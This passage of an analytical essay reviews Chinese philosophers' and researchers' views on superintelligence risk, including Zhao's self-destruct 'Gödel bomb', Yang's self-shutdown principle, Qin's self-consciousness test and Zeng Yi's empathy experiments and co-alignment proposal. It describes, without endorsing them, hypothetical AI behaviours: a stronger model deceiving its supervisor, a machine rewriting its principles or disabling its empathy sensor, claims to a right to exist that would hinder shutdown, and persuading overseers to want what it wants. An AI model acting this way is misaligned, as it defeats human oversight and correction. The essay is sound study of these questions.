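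The history of nuclear weapons partly supports Zhao. A treaty among sovereign states has kept the number of nuclear powers small without a world government, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. If a single self-conscious AI could end human control, even one such departure would be unacceptable. But an authority able to stop every laboratory would hold enormous power, and the states and companies it had to restrain would first have to agree to create it, by which time companies could already have built a dangerous machine.

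### The 2022 book and the "Gödel bomb"

In the title of a 2020 chapter, Zhao called the unlimited advance of technology a possible gamble. His 2022 book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, describes what humanity could lose. The "myth" is the arrival of a new kind of subject, and the "elegy" is for the people whose place in the world it would take. Zhao treats that arrival as an "ontological event". *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that he used the term, in an article of the same year, for an event that starts a new problem and gives human life and thought a new origin. His later, simpler test is whether an event is powerful enough to transform the structure of civilisation and the way people exist.

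The book keeps the self-destruct device and tianxia, and restates the argument in terms of a "super Turing machine" with subjectivity and free will, which could change its own programs and society's norms to suit its needs. It also defines super AI as AI that surpasses general AI and has self-consciousness. This makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative, because the definition rules out any example of dangerous super AI without self-consciousness. Someone might still build a machine that surpasses people in almost everything and never reflects on itself, and the definition gives no reason to think that machine would be safe.

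*Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang Qingfeng, 2025) reports that the "Gödel bomb", the best-known device of this sort, was a thought experiment that its proposer has since abandoned. The article's summary doesn't include the proposer's name. It is probably Zhao, because Yang discusses his work at length elsewhere and Zhao's bomb goes off when a machine turns against its own rules, the kind of self-reference on which Gödel's proof depends. If so, he abandoned the idea after the 2022 book, where he still recommended self-destruct mechanisms.

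Zhao's endorsement of Yang's book on superintelligence fits that reading. In the endorsement, which appears in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he writes that every strategy has shortcomings and may prove ineffective, that people still need better solutions, and that he hopes time will wait for them. Although an endorsement is an unlikely place to retract a proposal, and "may" leaves room for partial success, he makes no exception for the bomb or for tianxia.

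### Yang's alternative: humans as ends

Yang reviews four technical defences before proposing a replacement, and finds none of them settled. The first is a "scientist AI", which many people consider too idealistic. The second is "superalignment", or aligning a superintelligence, which requires the weaker party to control the stronger. The third is to slow superintelligence down by feeding models synthetic data until their quality collapses, which remains controversial. The fourth would weaken a superintelligence through distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

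Yang's own proposal is a superintelligence that switches itself off when asked, because its supreme principle is "humans as ends". In the Chinese article on the continuum theory, Yang says the Gödel bomb would fail and compares the machine's obedience to human self-sacrifice.

Yang's proposal avoids one weakness of the bomb, since a machine that wanted to shut down would not try to get round the mechanism. But it gives up the bomb's main advantage, which was not depending on what the machine wanted. A machine that can remake its own rules can also remake its supreme principle, so the proposal works only if the machine keeps choosing not to. "Humans as ends" also recalls Kant, who said that people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Kant based this on people's capacity for reason. A machine self-conscious in Zhao's sense would arguably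 share that capacity, and Kant's principle would then protect it too.

Yang also disagrees with Zhao about why a superintelligence would do harm. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's summary of the 2026 book, Yang thinks the greatest threat is autonomous logic rather than malevolence. Even an AI with aligned values could cause a "civilizational reset" by carrying out human goals without limit. This is more convincing than Zhao's fourth premise because it does not require the machine to hate anyone. It is also a problem for "humans as ends", since a machine could sincerely hold that principle and still pursue it too far. Obedience to a shutdown order would help only if people noticed the danger in time to give the order.

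Yang and colleagues have since described in more detail the contract that Yang hoped for between people and machines. Their "intelligent contracts" would monitor ethical friction as it arose, suspend conflicts and refer them to people for a decision. They contrast these with agreements that states make out of necessity, which a state may leave once it is strong enough. A superintelligence would be strong enough to leave from the start, so it would need some other reason to keep to an agreement.

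### Qin's test for a machine self

A world authority that wanted to forbid self-conscious machines would need a way to recognise one. Qin largely accepts Zhao's definition but complains that he only defines human self-consciousness, without showing how AI would acquire it or how anyone could test for it. The complaint is fair, and it matters more for Zhao than for most philosophers, because his division between safe and dangerous machines depends entirely on whether they are self-conscious.

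Qin first argues that machines already have enough language. Computer languages can express infinitely many things, so Qin concludes that they can express everything. This does not follow, since there are infinitely many even numbers and they include no odd ones. Qin's better point is that a machine may need to express only enough things, not everything.

Finally, Qin expects reflection to grow out of learning with some freedom over goals. Suppose a robot can choose between a route on which it has a 50% chance of losing an arm and a safe one. If it chooses the safe route without being ordered to, its judgement comes close to that of a self-conscious person.

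Qin builds the test on this, supposing that a mind ranks its options by what they achieve and by the burden they place on the mind itself. The ranking must be complete, so that any two options can be compared, and transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Qin imagines a robot forest ranger called Azhi that has to make two choices in a row, the second of which depends on the first.

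| Choice | Action | Value of the goal | Value to itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 | −10 (program destroyed) | 0 |
| First | 2 | 6 | −1 (less efficient) | 5 |
| First | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| First | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2-1, after 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 3-1, after 3 | 8 | −3 (hardware damaged) | 5 |
| Second | 4-1, after 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Azhi always picks action 1, it pursues the goal regardless of damage, and Qin classes it as having no self-consciousness. Action 2 followed by 2-1 gains 11 and loses 1, while action 3 followed by 3-1 gains 13 and loses 3, so both paths total 10. If training has led Azhi to prefer the first path, Qin says it shows, at least functionally, an awareness of its own value. In the full test, independent judges would compare Azhi's work with that of ordinary people, and Azhi would pass if they could hardly tell the two apart.

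Qin calls the two-step version an illustration and allows for longer ones. But the test's main fault is that it measures self-preservation, and more steps would not fix that. A programmer could add one line of code to make Azhi break ties in favour of less damage, and nobody would say the line had given it a self. A human ranger who ran into a fire to save a colleague would choose more like action 1, but she would be no less self-conscious. Yang's ideal superintelligence, which switches itself off for the sake of humanity, would look selfless in Qin's literal sense. Qin also criticises the Turing test for rewarding machines that fool their questioners, but the last stage of the new test likewise depends on whether judges can tell a machine from a person.

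The test also doesn't detect the kind of self-consciousness Zhao fears. Azhi could protect its arms perfectly without ever examining why it ranks its options as it does. A test for that kind of self-consciousness would have to show a machine finding one of its own basic rules, judging it and replacing it, which is dangerous to encourage in an experiment.

Qin is cautiously optimistic about the danger. Qin sensibly points out that people can intervene as AI develops, so it is a mistake to ask only what machines would do if left alone. Qin also argues from Gödel's theorem that human beings, after millions of years of evolution, are too complex for any formal system to match in overall ability. This misuses the theorem, which limits what formal systems can prove but does not show that human minds escape the limit. Qin further argues that an AI which spreads itself over many fields becomes weaker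 in each, but general-purpose models have improved in many fields at once since Qin wrote, which counts against this claim.

### Where Zhao and Cai part

Zhao and Cai both treat the self as decisive, but they disagree about when it begins. In the Cais' theory, it begins with a cell membrane, long before language, and makes shared concepts possible. For Zhao, it arrives only with a language that can express everything, including the mind that uses it. This difference affects how early a machine would count as a self. It does not explain why Cai is hopeful and Zhao afraid, because a creature with a boundary may defend it violently and a reflective mind may choose peace.

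Cai and Zhao disagree about Zhao's fourth premise, that AI would be most dangerous if it learned human values. Cai makes shared human values a condition of partnership between people and AI. If he accepted Zhao's premise, he would have to regard his super-brain, which joins people and machines in one network, as the worst possible design, because its machines would absorb human desires continuously. Without this premise, Zhao could still argue that a machine could rewrite its rules, but he would lose his reason for expecting it to be hostile.

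Cai has the stronger argument on this point. Keeping human values out of a machine would not make it safe, as Zhao's own worry about energy suggests, and a machine that didn't know what people value could not take care to protect those things. But Zhao is right that teaching a machine human values can go badly. People who love their families and countries have fought terrible wars on their behalf, and a machine could learn loyalty from people and be loyal to its own kind.

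## Zeng Yi on machine selfhood, alignment and slowing superintelligence

Zeng Yi shares Zhao Tingyang's worry that AI will learn bad behaviour from people, but he wants to give machines a self. He thinks a machine that knew from its own experience what harm is could recognise harm to others and want to prevent it. Zeng works at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where his group builds robots and brain-like networks, so he can test parts of his theory.

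### Five levels of self

Zeng, Feifei Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Brain-inspired and Self-based Artificial Intelligence* that current AI only processes information and that a machine without a self cannot really think. (Feifei Zhao is an AI researcher, not the philosopher Zhao Tingyang.) They propose building a self in stages, each depending on the ones below it.

| Level | What the machine gains | What the group has built |
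|---|---|---|
| 0. Perception and learning | Recognises things around it | A robot that identified 40 objects by sight, sound and touch with 94% accuracy |
| 1. Bodily self | Knows its own body and movements | Robots that pick out their own reflection |
| 2. Autonomous self | Explores, remembers and learns what its actions cause | Robots that learn by conditioning, and drones that learn by trial and error |
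| 3. Social self | Infers what others believe and feel | Robots that pass a false-belief test, and simulated agents that rescue each other |
| 4. Conceptual self | Has a life story, an identity, values and goals | No working system |

The group builds these systems from spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons send brief pulses as brain cells do. The connection between two neurons grows stronger when one regularly fires just before the other.

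In a test of the bodily self, three identical robots moved at random in front of a mirror. Each robot predicted from its own movements how its reflection should move, then chose the reflection whose path matched. When the researchers shone a laser on one robot's head, it touched the spot. Psychologists use a similar test to look for self-awareness in animals, but a chimpanzee that touches a mark on its face is interesting partly because nobody designed it to pass. The robot only has to match two paths, which a short program could do without any awareness.

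Zeng and colleagues say that the autonomous self culminates in self-consciousness, in which the machine is aware of its own existence and its effects on the world. Their evidence includes a network that reproduces 15 known features of classical conditioning, the kind of learning that made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a sound. This is weak evidence because sea slugs also learn by conditioning.

The false-belief test comes from child psychology. A child watches someone move a toy while another person is out of the room. To pass, the child must predict that the absent person will look in the old place. The group's network does this by suppressing its own view of the scene so that the other person's view guides the prediction.

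Only the conceptual self comes close to what Zhao Tingyang means by self-consciousness, because it would include an abstract understanding of the machine's own values and goals. Nobody in the group has built it, so the group's robots are well short of the machine Zhao fears.

### What people impose and what grows inside

In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues apply the idea of a machine self to superintelligence. Developers now align AI largely through human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This stops working once people can no longer tell which answers are good. A weaker AI could supervise a stronger one instead, and in one experiment supervision by a model at the level of GPT-2 recovered much of GPT-4's ability. But the stronger model might deceive its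 supervisor, and a superintelligence would have no clear motive to keep learning from a weaker supervisor.

Their own proposal starts with external oversight, in which people keep the final decision and set red lines that the AI may not cross, such as endangering people. Automated tools look for where the system's values differ from human ones, trace the cause and correct it. The safeguards change as the AI develops and human values change.

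The rest is supposed to develop inside the machine. It first gains a sense of its body, a store of experience and an awareness of what its actions cause. It then learns to infer people's thoughts and share their feelings, from which it develops moral intuition and then moral reasoning. The model for this is the evolution of mammals, in which a mother's care for her young gradually extended to mates, kin and the wider group.

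Zeng and colleagues also use the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming's teaching on good and evil. Before training, they say, an AI has neither, and training on human data gives it both. Human feedback is meant to teach it to know good from evil, but they think that knowing this requires understanding, and that understanding requires a self. They base this on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", and add that "you think, therefore you are" does not follow. This addition works against them, because if nobody can infer a self from outside, they cannot be sure that language models lack one or that their robots have one.

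They give good reasons for wanting both parts. A machine that can work out what people believe is better at helping them and also better at deceiving them, so outside checks have to catch what empathy fails to prevent. But outside rules cannot cover every case, and a machine that understood why harm matters might handle one that nobody foresaw.

The weak point in the argument is the step from the machine's own experience to ours. The paper expresses the hope that AI will treat others as it would like to be treated. This rule works between people because they can suffer in much the same ways. A machine that could restore itself from a backup might have little reason to fear destruction, so it could sincerely follow the rule with people and still badly underestimate how much death harms them.

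Co-alignment requires people to change as well as AI. Zeng and colleagues see no reason why a superintelligence would keep to conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. They list draft principles for people, including empathy and respect for an AI's privacy, and others for AI, including altruism and acceptance of constraints. Both sides would also owe each other trust and respect for autonomy. All of this applies only once AI reaches human level, because a weaker system could not help design the rules.

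It is unclear whether people or the superintelligence would prevail in a disagreement. Oversight gives people the final decision, but co-alignment lets the superintelligence help reshape the values that guide their decisions. A machine that was good at inferring what people think and feel could get its way by persuading them to want what it wanted, and the paper offers no test for distinguishing such persuasion from moral progress. A right to exist would also make it harder to justify switching the machine off. The authors admit that nothing guarantees harmony and that failure on either side would mean failure for both.

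### The empathy experiment

The group has tested the inner part of the proposal on a very small scale. In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Feifei Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) used a network with about 16,000 adjustable settings, whereas large language models have billions. The network controls agent A, which moves around a grid. When A runs into danger, its "negative emotion" neurons fire and its colour changes from green to red. Because the two happen together, the network links them. When A later sees agent B turn red, the same neurons fire in A.

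These neurons suppress simulated dopamine neurons. If S is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons and P is the rate the network predicts, then

δ(t) = S(t) − P(t)

P(t+1) = P(t) + 0.2 δ(t)

reward(t) = task reward(t) + 30 δ(t)

A loses 1 point for each step it takes and gains 10 for reaching its own goal. If it goes to a rescue square instead, B turns green, A's negative neurons stop firing, S rises above P and A earns a reward. The formula responds to changes in B's distress, so if the distress continues, δ shrinks by a fifth at each step, leaving only about a tenth of the original penalty after ten steps.

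The researchers varied A's empathy by inhibiting some of its emotion neurons, and measured it by how strongly these neurons still fired. They trained A for 2,000 rounds and counted rescues in blocks of ten. At 95% empathy, A ended up rescuing B in every round. At 70% it rescued B in five to nine rounds out of ten, at 45% in three to six, and at 20% or below in none. Rescues began once the reward for relieving B exceeded 47.3% of the combined reward for relief and the task. If A's own goal was worth 10 points, relief had to be worth about 9.

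A's willingness to help was also easy to exploit. When B had a 50% chance of faking distress in safe places, A made 63 useless rescues and 124 useful ones over ten trials, and reached its own goal in only four of them. When the researchers had A check whether B's surroundings were dangerous, the useless rescues stopped and A reached its goal every time. Feifei Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their deceiver was crude.

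In another test, three agents shared a field with ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gave every agent 6 points and took 4 from the agent that cleared it. Highly empathic agents cleared about 8.5 drifts on average, versus 6.7 for the best of four rival methods. This is a good result for cooperation but little evidence of self-sacrifice, because an agent still gains 2 points by clearing a drift.

The experiment shows that engineers can wire a simple network so that another agent's distress counts against the network's own reward, and that the strength of this wiring predicts how often the network helps. It does not show that altruism arose by itself, because the researchers gave the empathy signal extra weight so that helping would come first, which is as much a human choice as writing a rule would be.

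The design may also fail in stronger systems. A acts to stop its own negative signal, and on the grid it can do so only by rescuing B. A more capable machine could look away, switch off the sensor or paint B green. It could also inhibit its own emotion neurons, as the researchers did to A. Zhao Tingyang fears machines that can rewrite their own rules, and such a machine could remove its empathy if it judged the drawbacks too great.

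### Zeng's public warnings

In his July 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council, published as the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), Zeng said that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. He argued that in the short term, people have no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses. In the long term, they have given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and finding one may take decades. Super co-alignment is best read as his attempt to supply that reason.

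For Zeng, AI can be dangerous in the short term without having a self. On this he differs sharply from Zhao Tingyang, for whom a machine without self-consciousness can remain a tool. In the same briefing, Zeng said that there is no "I" in current models and called it misleading for chatbots to say "I think". He asked for human control over all AI-enabled weapons and human responsibility for any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also wanted AI kept out of diplomatic negotiations and suggested that the Council set up a working group.

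Zeng has signed several warnings about AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that studies extinction risk from AI, records that he signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. That May he also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted only three Chinese experts among its more than 370 signatories. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists, lists him as a signatory of its Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements.

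It is uncertain whether Zeng signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names two Chinese signatories, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin. The Future of Life Institute, which published the statement, does not include Zeng in its selection of prominent signatories either. But tens of thousands of people signed, so his absence from these lists does not show that he refused.

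Zeng is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and directs a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and superalignment, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. Several of the super co-alignment paper's authors belong to both. It helps that the people who want to build a machine self also study how to make it safe, but others should also judge whether they have succeeded.

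In February 2026 China Daily published excerpts from Zeng's interview with Peng Fei of People's Daily. Zeng treated artificial general intelligence as a tool, but said that a life-like, conscious superintelligence would be harder to control because people would probably not understand many of its thoughts and actions. He said its great ability could amplify even a small mismatch between its goals and human values into a catastrophe. He thinks developers can manage privacy leaks and disinformation through repeated attack, defence and evaluation, but he doubts that human feedback will align a superintelligence.

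Zeng advised slowing down. He said developers should not lower safety guardrails to protect a model's performance, and that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. He also said one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everyone would take global cooperation, which he wants an international institution to coordinate. Slowing down would restrict companies less than the prohibition in the October statement, and Zeng did not name a danger sign or capability level at which they should stop altogether.

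He was blunter in July 2026 at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. 观察者网's news report *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* ("Zeng Yi: The risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always existed", 2026) quotes him as saying that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI. He said that nobody will ever build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe, and concluded that people should never let AI make decisions for them. The conclusion is too strong, since nobody can prove a surgeon or an aircraft perfectly safe either, but it makes more sense for irreversible decisions, such as using nuclear weapons.

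### Why build a machine with a self?

Zeng warns that superintelligence will have a consciousness of its own, yet his group tries to build machines with selves and calls this work a foundation for superintelligence. Part of the conflict comes from the word "self". A robot that can recognize itself in a mirror has a self only in the sense that it keeps a model of its body, and such a robot is not dangerous. But in the 2024 paper, the autonomous self culminates in self-consciousness, so Zeng cannot dismiss the conflict as verbal.

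Zeng's answer is to start early. The 2025 paper compares current AI to a child and recommends giving it a sense of self and empathy while people can still control it. On this view, as the AI grew stronger, it would remember what harm was like and care about weaker beings, including people. In the interview, Zeng adds that superintelligence may develop self-awareness in any case. If it does, the choice is whether that self grows up with empathy.

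This answer is hard to reconcile with his claim that a machine can think only if people build it with a self as its foundation. If a self has to be built, people could decide not to build one. Zeng could reply that a superintelligence without a self would also be dangerous, since it could follow rules but could not understand why harm is wrong. This is his better argument, and it fits his short-term warning about AI that has no "I". But it implies only that a self is necessary for morality, and leaves open whether a self is enough.

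The order of the levels creates a further risk. Empathy belongs to the social self, which draws on experience the machine collects earlier as an autonomous self. A project that followed this plan would therefore produce a machine with motives and a sense of its own interests before one that cared about anyone else. If funding ran out halfway, or a company copied only the useful early stages, the result would be the kind of self Zeng warns about.

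His timing argument also depends on early lessons lasting. Engineers keep retraining their models, and no experiment has followed an empathic network as it grew into a far more capable one. The companies closest to superintelligence are building language models, so the method would have to work in those before people lost control of them.

### Zeng and Cai on living with machines

Zeng and Cai both ground the self in a body. The Cais begin with a cell membrane, whereas Zeng's robots find the boundary between themselves and the world by predicting their own movements and checking the predictions against what they see. This makes part of the idea of a bodily self testable, though it does not show that the robots feel anything.

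Under the Cais' account of pain, a machine has no reason to care about anyone else's pain. Feifei Zhao and colleagues address this gap by making one agent's distress activate another agent's distress neurons. Their solution is primitive and easy to switch off, but Cai offers no mechanism for making a machine care about others.

Cai and Zeng both hope that people and AI will live in symbiosis. Cai presents it as the next stage of history, "Life++", and makes partnership depend on ethical guidelines and shared values, but he does not say how engineers would build those values into a machine. Zeng treats symbiosis as something people could fail to achieve. He says it requires building empathy into AI early, testing for hidden misalignment, keeping human control and creating an international body to coordinate safety.

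Cai and Zeng want governments to act on different dangers. Cai's licensing scheme deals mainly with faulty or malicious avatars, whereas Zeng's proposals are meant to prevent human extinction. Zeng also signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, which Cai neither endorsed nor rejected.
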